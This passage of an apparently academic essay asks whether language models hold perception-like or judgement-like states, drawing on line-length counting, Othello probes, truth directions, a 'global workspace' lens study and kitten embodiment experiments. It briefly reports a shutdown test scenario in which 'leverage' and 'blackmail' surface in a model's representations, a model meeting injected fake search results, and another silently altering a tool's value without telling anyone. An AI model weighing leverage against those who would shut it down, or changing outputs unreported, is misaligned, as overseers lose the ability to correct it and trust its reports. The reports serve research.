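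One boundary head would not be enough, since the first responds in much the same way whether 5 or 17 characters remain on the line. Other heads are sensitive over different ranges, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter. The resulting features resemble boundary cells, which are active when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

The model also has to take the next word into account. In the researchers' main example, a line limited to 50 characters has reached 42 after the word "called", and the next word should be "aluminum". That word needs nine characters with its space and only eight remain, so the model breaks the line. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. When it adds the two together, a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those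 that don't. The researchers built such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word, not from its measurement of the line.

### Interventions and illusions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the subspace that contains it. The model's predictions became much worse where the text had a newline, and hardly changed elsewhere. They then returned to the line ending in "called" and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for some other count *c*:

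*a*′ = *a* − μ₄₂ + μ*c*

Here μ₄₂ and μ*c* are the two averages. Making this change in only the six dimensions, in three early layers, altered whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

The removal experiment shows that line breaking depends on something in the subspace, and the substitution experiment shows that it depends on the count. The state is therefore a representation in the strict sense, because it carries information that the model uses. It probably also meets Block's second condition, since different counts lead to different decisions. But the substitutions used a single passage, and because breaking a line is a yes-or-no choice, the model's decision shows only whether the altered count is above or below a threshold.

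The "visual illusions" came from studying what else the counting heads respond to. In the lists of code changes produced by git, a tool programmers use to track them, the characters "@@" mark the start of a changed passage, and counting the length of a line from that point can make sense. Some heads that normally draw on the previous newline also draw on "@@" in these lists. The researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" passage while keeping the length of the lines the same. The heads responded to it there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

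To check that this was not just the effect of adding nonsense, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters. The newline originally had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately, and the newline remained the most likely next token. A few pairs, nearly all of them code symbols or separators, lowered it much more. The pairs that drew the counting heads away from the newline most tended to lower its probability most. The "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it which of two texts was shorter. The model answered correctly if the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, as it should if it was counting from "@@".

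These errors are strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted them from it, but much weaker evidence that the model perceives. People also make mistakes in arithmetic when a misleading cue leads them to apply the wrong rule, and those mistakes are not called illusions. Zöllner's illusion, by contrast, persists even when the viewer knows the lines are parallel. The study does not include the equivalent test, which would be to tell the model that "@@" is two ordinary characters and see whether it still miscounts. Gurnee and colleagues claim no direct analogy with human illusions.

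### Open models

Anthropic does not release Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several model families.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
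| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |

The main finding holds up. Models that break lines well mostly have a smooth, ordered curve, and their dictionaries contain features that are most active at particular points in the line. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 despite having fewer parameters, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data made the difference.

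Unlike in Haiku, the count is easiest to read in later layers. The probes also do less well, and three dimensions capture most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku. Models in the Gemma-3 family placed 64 to 75 per cent of newlines correctly, but the probe reached an R² of only 0.49 in the one Gemma-3 model that Sinii and Balagansky examined. Either that model relies on something other than the count, or a linear probe is the wrong tool for reading it.

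The use of a single width also leaves it unclear whether these states track the number of characters so far or the fraction of the line already full. When every line holds up to 150 characters, the two always rise together. The web edition from T-Tech, where both researchers work, reports that in the better models the curve goes round once in about 155 positions. That is close to the width of the line and would fit either quantity. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. Sinii and Balagansky also made no interventions, so their results show where the information is but not whether the models use it.

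Stronger evidence comes from Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a helix in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model missed the right place for a line break by an average of 13.5 characters, over line widths of up to 300. They then trained it to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the correct breaks brought it down to 4.6. The shape of the representation therefore has something to do with how well the model performs. But copying the improved shape into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed other things as well.

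It is less clear how far the pattern extends to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) study three open models and report simple curves for the depth of nested brackets and for table columns, two or three dimensions for indentation, and no orderly curve for the size of numbers. The result for brackets is doubtful because, in their own comparison, the activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands out. The single dimension they report for brackets may therefore mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

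### The Othello network

An earlier network, trained on the board game Othello, is often cited as evidence that a model can represent a scene it has never been shown. Othello players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them over. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. The list gives the square of each new disc but not which discs flipped. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network hardly ever predicted an illegal move.

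Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about a fifth of the time. More complex probes were wrong on less than 2 per cent of squares. The team then altered the activations so that one disc appeared to have changed colour, and the network's predicted moves mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could produce it.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "theirs" one move later, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a single weighted sum cannot do. The network does not need to track the colours themselves, because the legal moves depend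 only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

Later work supports the finding that the network represents the board, but complicates the account of how it does so. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board with many narrow rules about particular squares, not with one general rule for flipping discs. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that when a network trained on Othello is adapted to output whole boards, the boards often contain mistakes that don't change which moves are legal. The network may therefore keep only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. That would make it a poor model of the game, but its state could still be called perception-like, because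 perception also leaves out a great deal.

### Comparing the cases with the marks

| Mark | Line length in Haiku | Board in the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional form | Later steps compare it with other lengths | A label for each square, on which the legal moves depend |
| Concepts | Works at many widths and affects answers about length; little tested otherwise | Serves one game |
| Gradation | Graded in step with the number of characters | None: a square is empty, mine or theirs |
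| Tie to the input | Updated at every token, starts again on each line | Includes squares that the latest moves do not mention |
| Viewpoint | Space remaining depends on the current position | Changes with whose turn it is |
| Stance | Guides the output; nobody has tested whether the model can set it aside | Guides the output; same gap |

Haiku's count of the characters in a line most resembles perception in being graded. A middle value on its curve represents an intermediate length, whereas a middle value on Llama's weekday curve represented uncertainty between two days. The comparison with the next word is harder to classify. Haiku adds two graded quantities and checks the result against a boundary, which is closer to how a pair of scales compares two weights than to reasoning from premises. The comparison looks like an inference when put into words, for example that eight characters remain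 and the word needs nine, so it doesn't fit.

The explicit question about two texts suggests that the count is more like a judgement than a perception. If the same count can lead both to a line break and to a stated answer, Haiku can use it for more than one purpose, as it could use a judgement. This is only a first sign of a concept, because people also report what they perceive, and nobody has shown that Haiku uses the count in longer chains of reasoning.

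The count's connection to the input is easy to overrate, because the attention heads can still access the line's earlier tokens at every step, so the model never has to maintain the count without them. The recorded width of earlier lines seems more like a memory than a perception, because those lines are already complete.

The Othello network is the better example of a viewpoint. A disc can stay black for many moves while the network's representation of it changes every turn, as we would expect from a perspective. But this perspective is a player's and has no distance or angle, so it is more like the difference between "I" and "you" than between near and far. In Haiku, the line width stays fixed while the remaining space shrinks, much as a wall gets closer when someone walks towards it. That is more like a spatial viewpoint, although it has only one dimension.

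### Whether "perceive" is a metaphor

A follower of Merleau-Ponty would not accept any of this as perception. Haiku has no body to move and no way to get a better look at a line, so nothing in it corresponds to the pull towards a better view that Kelly describes. Later layers make the count more precise, but only by further processing the same tokens, much as a person might squint at a distant sign and work out what it must say without moving closer.

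The limit on line width is arguably something like a norm for Haiku, but it concerns how long a line may be, whereas Kelly's norm concerns how good a view is. The boundary heads track how near the text is to the limit, and the model responds with a newline that changes its own next input. This is a real loop between sensing and acting, which a network that labels photographs lacks. But a thermostat also acts to keep a quantity within a limit, and it does so without having a better or worse view of the room.

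Gurnee and colleagues could best reply by rejecting the requirement that a perceiver feel a pull towards a better view. Vision scientists speak of perception when the early visual system registers an edge, whether or not the person feels such a pull. Block defines perception by its format and does not mention a felt norm. If the word should be applied according to a state's format and how the system uses it, then Haiku's count qualifies on several points, and the lack of a body doesn't matter. The researchers themselves make the more modest suggestion that "perception" is a more evocative name for what the early layers do than "detokenizing", the usual term for assembling tokens into words.

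The reply rebuts the claim that the word is *only* a metaphor, because it points to testable properties, and some of the tests could have failed. For example, a model might have kept the count as a set of unrelated labels. But this format and use are not unique to perception. Beck's hummingbird also relies on graded quantities, and Beck does not count its timing as perception. Haiku's count also accumulates over a stretch of text, so it may resemble the bird's sense of elapsed time as much as it resembles sight.

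It is also unclear what the model is supposed to perceive. The archival edition's abstract uses the phrase "visual properties of text", but the length of a line in characters is visual only for someone who looks at the page. Haiku has learned how long its tokens are and adds up the lengths. A blind person who knew how to spell every word could do the same, and we would say she was keeping track of the line's length, not seeing the line. It seems reasonable to call the count a perception-like representation of length, because it is graded and tied to the current position in the text. But those properties are not enough to show that the model sees the line, and the study gives no evidence that it does.

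## Evidence for judgement-like states: truth, belief and reportable thought

Haiku's count of the characters in a line can be more or less accurate, but having that count is different from affirming that the line is full. Researchers looking for states that do affirm something have mostly started by giving a language model true and false statements and checking whether its activations differ consistently between the two.

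### Finding a truth direction

The simplest method takes the average activation at the end of many true statements and subtracts the average for many false ones:

*t* = μ_true − μ_false

Researchers call *t* a truth direction. To classify a new statement with activation *a*, they compute the score *a*·*t*, as with a linear probe, and check which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on.

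The table gives hypothetical activations for a layer with two units. If a researcher uses only the two statements without "not", *t* is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). If she uses all four, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so *t* is (2, 0). The halfway point is zero in both cases, and a positive score means "true".

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
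|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first direction gets both negated statements wrong because it relies heavily on the second unit. That unit is positive whenever a sentence mentions Paris together with France, with or without "not". It measures whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth of the sentence only when the sentence isn't negated.

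### Topics, negation and conversations

Real models behave much like this invented one. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on activations for statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics. On topics left out of its training data, it was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the language model. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied the subtraction method to LLaMA-2 models and found that the directions transferred better between datasets in larger models.

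The researchers also showed a model several statements labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one, and added the truth direction to the activations for the unlabelled statement. This made the model more likely to label a false statement as true, and subtracting the direction from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect. Directions found by subtracting averages had larger effects than those found by fitting a probe, although in the larger models both kinds classified statements about equally well.

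Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon reported that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that a direction learned from affirmative statements about cities worked for affirmative statements about science, but not for negated ones. It proposed that models have one direction that separates true from false regardless of wording and another that reverses when "not" appears, like the two units in the table. A classifier that used both was right about 94 per cent of the time. Directions learned from affirmative and negated statements together also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or".

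Later work has clarified when the failures occur. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Truth directions were more consistent in the more capable models, so some of the early failures probably came from weak models rather than from the probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probe ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with the false ones above the true ones, but by the middle layers it ranked them well. This is what we would expect if a model first represents the link between Paris and France and only later takes the "not" into account.

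In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), truth probes trained on single statements could detect a lie at the end of a short conversation, but did very poorly when the lie came earlier in a longer one. They improved significantly when the researchers ended each one with a fixed phrase asking the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation. The model may therefore compute whether an earlier statement was true mainly when something prompts it to.

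### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that a state inside a language model should meet to count as a belief. They wrote about beliefs in general, but the conditions also suit judgements.

| Condition | Requirement | How a truth direction does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model has the relevant information | Good on simple facts |
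| Coherence | States for related claims fit together, so that "p" and "not p" don't both count as true | Bad in early layers, good in the middle layers of capable models |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state does the job across subjects and settings | Good across topics, poor across long conversations |
| Use | The model's later processing depends on the state | Shown for labelling statements; otherwise uncertain |

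Accuracy is the easiest condition to meet and the least informative, because a probe selected for accuracy will usually be accurate. Coherence need not be perfect, since people also hold conflicting beliefs. Use is the most important condition for distinguishing a judgement from information that a probe can merely read. The intervention in *The Geometry of Truth* is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdict when it is prompted for one. But someone who judges that Paris is in Japan will also expect to pay there in yen. A stronger test would push the activations for "Paris is in Japan" towards truth and then check whether the model's answer about the currency in Paris changes too.

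*Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier findings that make the last condition harder to assess. Orgad and colleagues found that a model's activations can contain the correct answer even when the model writes a wrong one. In a study by Kumaran, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the user the answer or withhold it. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities they had assigned to the words of their answers, once calibrated, tracked correctness. The signal that best matches the facts may therefore differ from the one that determines whether a model gives its answer, although a judgement would normally be expected to do both.

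### Truth or what texts assert

*The Geometry of Truth* tested whether a truth direction only measures how likely a sentence is to appear in text. It trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. On datasets where true statements tended to be the less likely ones, these probes did worse than chance at detecting truth. So the models contain some information relevant to truth that sentence probability does not explain.

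The direction might track what texts tend to *assert*, and this is harder to rule out. Millions of pages state that Paris is in France, and a model could learn this pattern whether or not the pages were right. Most test statements are textbook facts, which are both true and often asserted. Better tests would use popular misconceptions, facts that changed recently, or claims that nobody has written down, such as "48,217 plus 5,391 is 53,608". If a direction learned from statements about cities and animals also separated true sums of this kind from false ones, frequent assertion would be a poor explanation.

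However, the rival reading confuses where a state comes from with what it is about. Someone who knows Warsaw only from an atlas still has beliefs about the city, so the sceptic needs the stronger claim that the model represents only *that texts say* Paris is in France. To test that claim, a researcher could give the model good evidence that the texts on some subject are wrong, and see whether the direction tracks what the texts say or what the evidence supports. *Not One Belief* uses a related design, in which the researchers fit a probe after the model's first answer, freeze it, and track its readings after the user speaks again. Current evidence supports calling these directions sensitive to truth in familiar subjects, but leaves open whether they represent truth as such.

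### Reading whole attitudes

Even a perfect truth direction is seriously limited because the researcher has to supply the statement. It can show whether the model represents "Paris is in France" as true when given those words, but not what the model represents when it answers an ordinary question. A yes-or-no readout also cannot show that the state it reads is propositional.

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability has the more ambitious aim of recording a system's propositional attitudes as they occur, which he calls thought logging. While a model plans a trip, for example, the log might record that the model judges the museum to be closed on Monday, gives rain a probability of 0.3 and has the goal of keeping the cost under 200 euros. This would let people explain a network's behaviour as they explain one another's. Thought logging faces at least three obstacles.

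The first is binding. Existing methods mostly find concepts, and a list of active concepts is not a proposition. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" involve the same three concepts, but one can be true while the other is false, so a log has to show which concept plays which role.

A model that makes judgements also has to distinguish between different attitudes to the same proposition. A model that reads a detective story, considers a hypothesis and gives evidence about a real crime may represent "the butler did it" in all three cases, but it should affirm the proposition in at most one. This matters for detecting lies, because a liar asserts what she judges to be false. Williams and colleagues therefore leave open whether today's most advanced models have the states that lying requires.

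Finally, too many interpretations may be acceptable. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. More evidence rules out some pairs of attitudes, but others always remain. Philosophers often choose the interpretation that makes a person most reasonable. Applying that rule to a network could lead us to attribute human-like beliefs to it simply because the interpreter is human. Chalmers can reply that interventions provide evidence that behaviour alone doesn't, and that a log would be useful even if it recorded only the attitudes that affect what the system does next.

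### The reportable workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for whatever a model is able to put into words. They drew on global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which specialised processes mostly work separately and without awareness, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many of them. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

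The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave a matrix *J* for each layer, which they combined with the matrix *W* that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens:

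scores = *W* · norm(*J a*)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation *a* generally disposes the model to say, now or later. On a single prompt, a state might lead indirectly to the word "rugby", and the averaging removes most such accidents. The group calls this method the Jacobian lens. It provides one direction in activation space per token, and the J-space consists of activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer.

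In the most important experiments, the researchers replaced one concept in the model's activation with another and left the rest unchanged. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

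Another test used one concept in several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

The lens finds directions by their effect on words, so changing those directions should unsurprisingly affect words. The group therefore built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer on 28 per cent of trials, and on 6 per cent when the researchers also kept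 the inside part at its original value. Most of the outside part's effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

These results are the best evidence so far for judgement-like states. "Spider" works somewhat like a premise, because the model derives the number of legs from it, and "France" has the same function in different thoughts, as a concept should. But a single word is not a proposition, and the group acknowledges that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three combine, so the binding problem remains. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name.

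It also remains unclear what attitude the model takes toward the concepts it represents. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" appeared in the lens before the model answered. Those words could reflect a plan to blackmail him or only the recognition that someone could. Without interventions, the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials.

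*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations in these models are unusually accessible. They are less sure that these form a single stream, since different representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, tried the method with two colleagues on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They confirmed several findings, some only weakly, but did not confirm those on poetry and arithmetic. For facts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

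Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. If so, the model need not have reasoned from France to Paris. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the middle step took effect at layers about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda considers this good evidence against the simpler explanation for that model.

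### Two kinds of state in one network

Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Only the first two tasks depended on "Spanish" in the J-space, although it had appeared in the lens during all four.

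The group then returned to line lengths. In the table, the swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task for the same passage | Normal result | Number words in the lens | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | None | Unchanged |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | At 20 positions | 65 |
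| Give the first letter of that number | F | At more than 20 positions | S |

Ten other passages gave similar results. All three tasks require the length of the line, but number words appear only when the model has to state the length or reason about it. It never writes a number for the last answer.

This is good evidence that a single network can have both kinds of state. The count used for line breaks was the strongest perception-like case so far. When a question requires the line's length, the network also represents it in a form that it can report and use in a further step. This resembles the difference between seeing that a line is nearly full and judging that it has 46 characters. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study traced the graded count in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody has traced how one form is converted into the other. Gurnee and colleagues also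 say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

The two kinds of state also differ in how much the model depends on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, the model could still classify sentiment, extract answers from a passage and judge whether sentences were grammatical. But its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

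Another experiment suggests where in a network graded states become discrete. The researchers replaced the name of a country with a numerical mixture of two names, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activations also changed gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country and then switched abruptly to those for the other.

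The experiment shows that the network settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Both perception and judgement have to do this, so the result does not show that the network moves from perception-like to judgement-like states. Perception can switch abruptly between interpretations, as in binocular rivalry. The early layers are also not perceiving anything halfway between France and China, since no such country exists.

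The J-space also differs from human thought because it consists of words, while people can hold images in mind too. The group suggests that this may be because a language model can act only by producing tokens, and predicts that models able to generate images could develop a visual part. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, note that the model lacks a body that has a particular location and can feel pleasure or pain. They think this lack makes any representation the model has of itself very unlike a person's, but does not stop the model from having a workspace.

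### Whether judgement asks for more

Some philosophers would deny that any of these states are judgements, however well they work as premises. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from reckoning, the calculation that computers do well. In Smith's view, a system must be committed to the world in order to judge. It has to distinguish the way things are from the way it represents them, care about the difference, and give up a representation that turns out to be wrong. Nothing is at stake for a navigation program when it mistakenly directs a driver into a lake.

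Smith is right that judgement requires more than carrying information and deriving answers from it. But his requirement has separate parts, and networks may meet some of them. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results about Anthropic. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" appeared in the lens, and the model left the results out of its answer. In another, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's incorrect value with the correct one without telling anyone. Both models apparently distinguished what a source reported from what was true.

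None of these experiments provide evidence that networks care about the world. One can reply to Smith that caring concerns what kind of system does the judging, whereas the comparison between judgement and perception concerns the structure and use of particular states. If nothing in a network can count as a judgement because the network doesn't care about the world, then nothing in it can probably count as a perception either. The argument from caring therefore gives no reason to think that the network's states are closer to one than to the other.

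Inferentialists set a social condition for making a claim. For Robert Brandom, someone who claims that a sheet of paper is white undertakes a commitment. Other people may ask her for reasons, and if she can't give any, she loses her entitlement to the claim. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models never take on such commitments. In this view, people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences, and an output counts as a claim only because someone treats it as one. Neither a more capable model nor evidence about its activations would change this, because the criterion depends on a position in a social practice, not on anything inside the system. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

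This argument is persuasive about assertion. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, nobody can hold it accountable for what it said as they could a doctor. The argument is less persuasive about judgement, since people make many judgements they never share. An inferentialist can answer that people learn private judgement from public argument, and that without shared norms one state merely causes another. The step from "ant" to "6" would then be an event in the network that people call *correct*.

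A functional theorist can reply that training sets its own standard, because it strengthened the steps that led to successful predictions. A step can fail by that standard even when nobody is checking. Brandom would not count this as the kind of correctness that reasons require. But his standard also excludes babies and animals, so anyone who thinks a one-year-old can judge that her cup is empty has grounds to accept a weaker standard.

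## Networks and animals trained with and without senses or movement

To test whether a body affects what is learned, researchers compare learners that differ in their senses or ability to move but are otherwise as alike as possible. They need this comparison because finding a perception-like state in a network doesn't show whether a body would have changed it.

Networks or animals trained with and without senses or movement may differ in the format or content of their representations, or only in accuracy, as when one thermometer reads to the nearest degree and another to the nearest tenth. A body that only made representations more accurate would matter to engineers, but the view held by Merleau-Ponty's followers requires the body to change what people's perceptions present or how they present it.

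It is hard to vary senses or movement without changing something else. A network that receives images as well as text has usually trained on more data, and it needs extra layers to process the images. An animal that walks around usually sees more than an animal that sits still.

### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to give pairs of kittens the same visual experience while letting only one kitten in each pair move itself. They raised the kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions on a carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same moving scene. Only the walking kitten could connect what it saw with its own steps.

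Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens put out their paws when they approached a surface, blinked at an oncoming object and avoided a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) recounts that the active kittens did as well as kittens raised normally, while the passive ones had fundamental problems. The passive kittens did not distinguish the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side.

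In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried around had just made kittens timid. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten avoided the visual cliff when using the first eye but not when using the second. General timidity can't explain this difference, because both eyes belonged to the same animal.

A lack of attention might explain why carried kittens failed to tell the two sides of the visual cliff apart. Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars racing round a track. These kittens learned to tell the two sides apart, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. Attention could also account for the 1970 result if a carried kitten pays little attention to the passing scene, and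 so learns little through the eye it uses only while being carried.

Held had found something similar in adults. People wearing prisms that shifted the scene sideways corrected for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Later experimenters got people to adapt without moving. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps because it supplies information, and that the same information can sometimes come from other sources.

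The tests also recorded only what the kittens did, not what they saw. A kitten that walks over the deep side may see the drop but not have learned to guide its steps by sight. In a related experiment, kittens that had never seen their own paws stretched them out towards a surface, so they had evidently registered it, but they could not aim them. The results therefore fit less accurate visually guided movement at least as well as a change in visual content, and because they are purely behavioural, they cannot show a difference in format.

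*Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that the results cast doubt on whether animals have passive cognitive representations at all. This does not follow, because walking could help to form a representation that the animal later uses while sitting still. The passive kittens also had bodies, so the experiment tests the weaker claim that an animal must move itself while it learns to see. Walk's kittens are evidence against even that claim, at least for walking.

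### Colours learned from text

A network trained only on text lacks far more than the kitten in the basket did. Colour is a good subject for comparing such a network with people, because vision scientists have measured how similar colours look. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a modest match in three text-trained models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which distance roughly corresponds to how different two colours look.

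They used similarity analysis and also fitted a linear map from the activations to the coordinates. Williams reports that the match was unlikely to be due to chance with either method. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. People tend to name warm colours more precisely, which suggests that the match depends on how people talk. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) draw a parallel with people born with little or no sight, who respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

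Even networks that receive colour signals can arrange colours in unfamiliar ways, so the missing sense may not explain the modest fit. Of the five networks trained for colour constancy, only one had a layer that closely matched the human arrangement, which suggests that architecture can lower the match even when the input is right. The three language models were also small and trained on little text by current standards.

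Like a colour chart, a text-trained model lacks content about particular patches of colour, because its input doesn't include the colour of a given cushion unless someone has written it down. Its activations could still be as graded as those of a network with a camera. Lacking sight therefore removes some content and may reduce accuracy, but the comparison gives no reason to think that it changes the format of the representations.

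### Ratings of smell, sight and movement

Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings people had given in two large surveys. Seven of the rating scales were "non-sensorimotor", such as how pleasant or exciting the word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much a person experiences "flower" by smelling, and five concerned movements of the mouth, hands, legs, torso and head. The researchers tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, using nearly the same instructions people had received.

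The benchmark was the agreement between one person and another. The table shows the number of scales on which a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably lower than this benchmark.

| Model | Training input | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
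| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The ratings alone cannot show whether the cause is the training data or the models' lack of a body.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, but a newer model would be expected to do better anyway, so the researchers compared its gains across rating scales. In people's ratings, some scales correlate strongly with vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine or how much one experiences it by touch, while others, such as taste, hardly do. The more strongly a scale correlated with vision, the more GPT-4 had improved on it. This correlation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's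 gains over PaLM.

This pattern is better evidence than the overall scores for an effect of training on images. It is still confounded, because the models in each pair differ in more than their training on images, and the companies disclosed little about how they trained them. Gemini also fell short of the human benchmark on all six sensory scales, including sight, so training on images does not guarantee human-like ratings.

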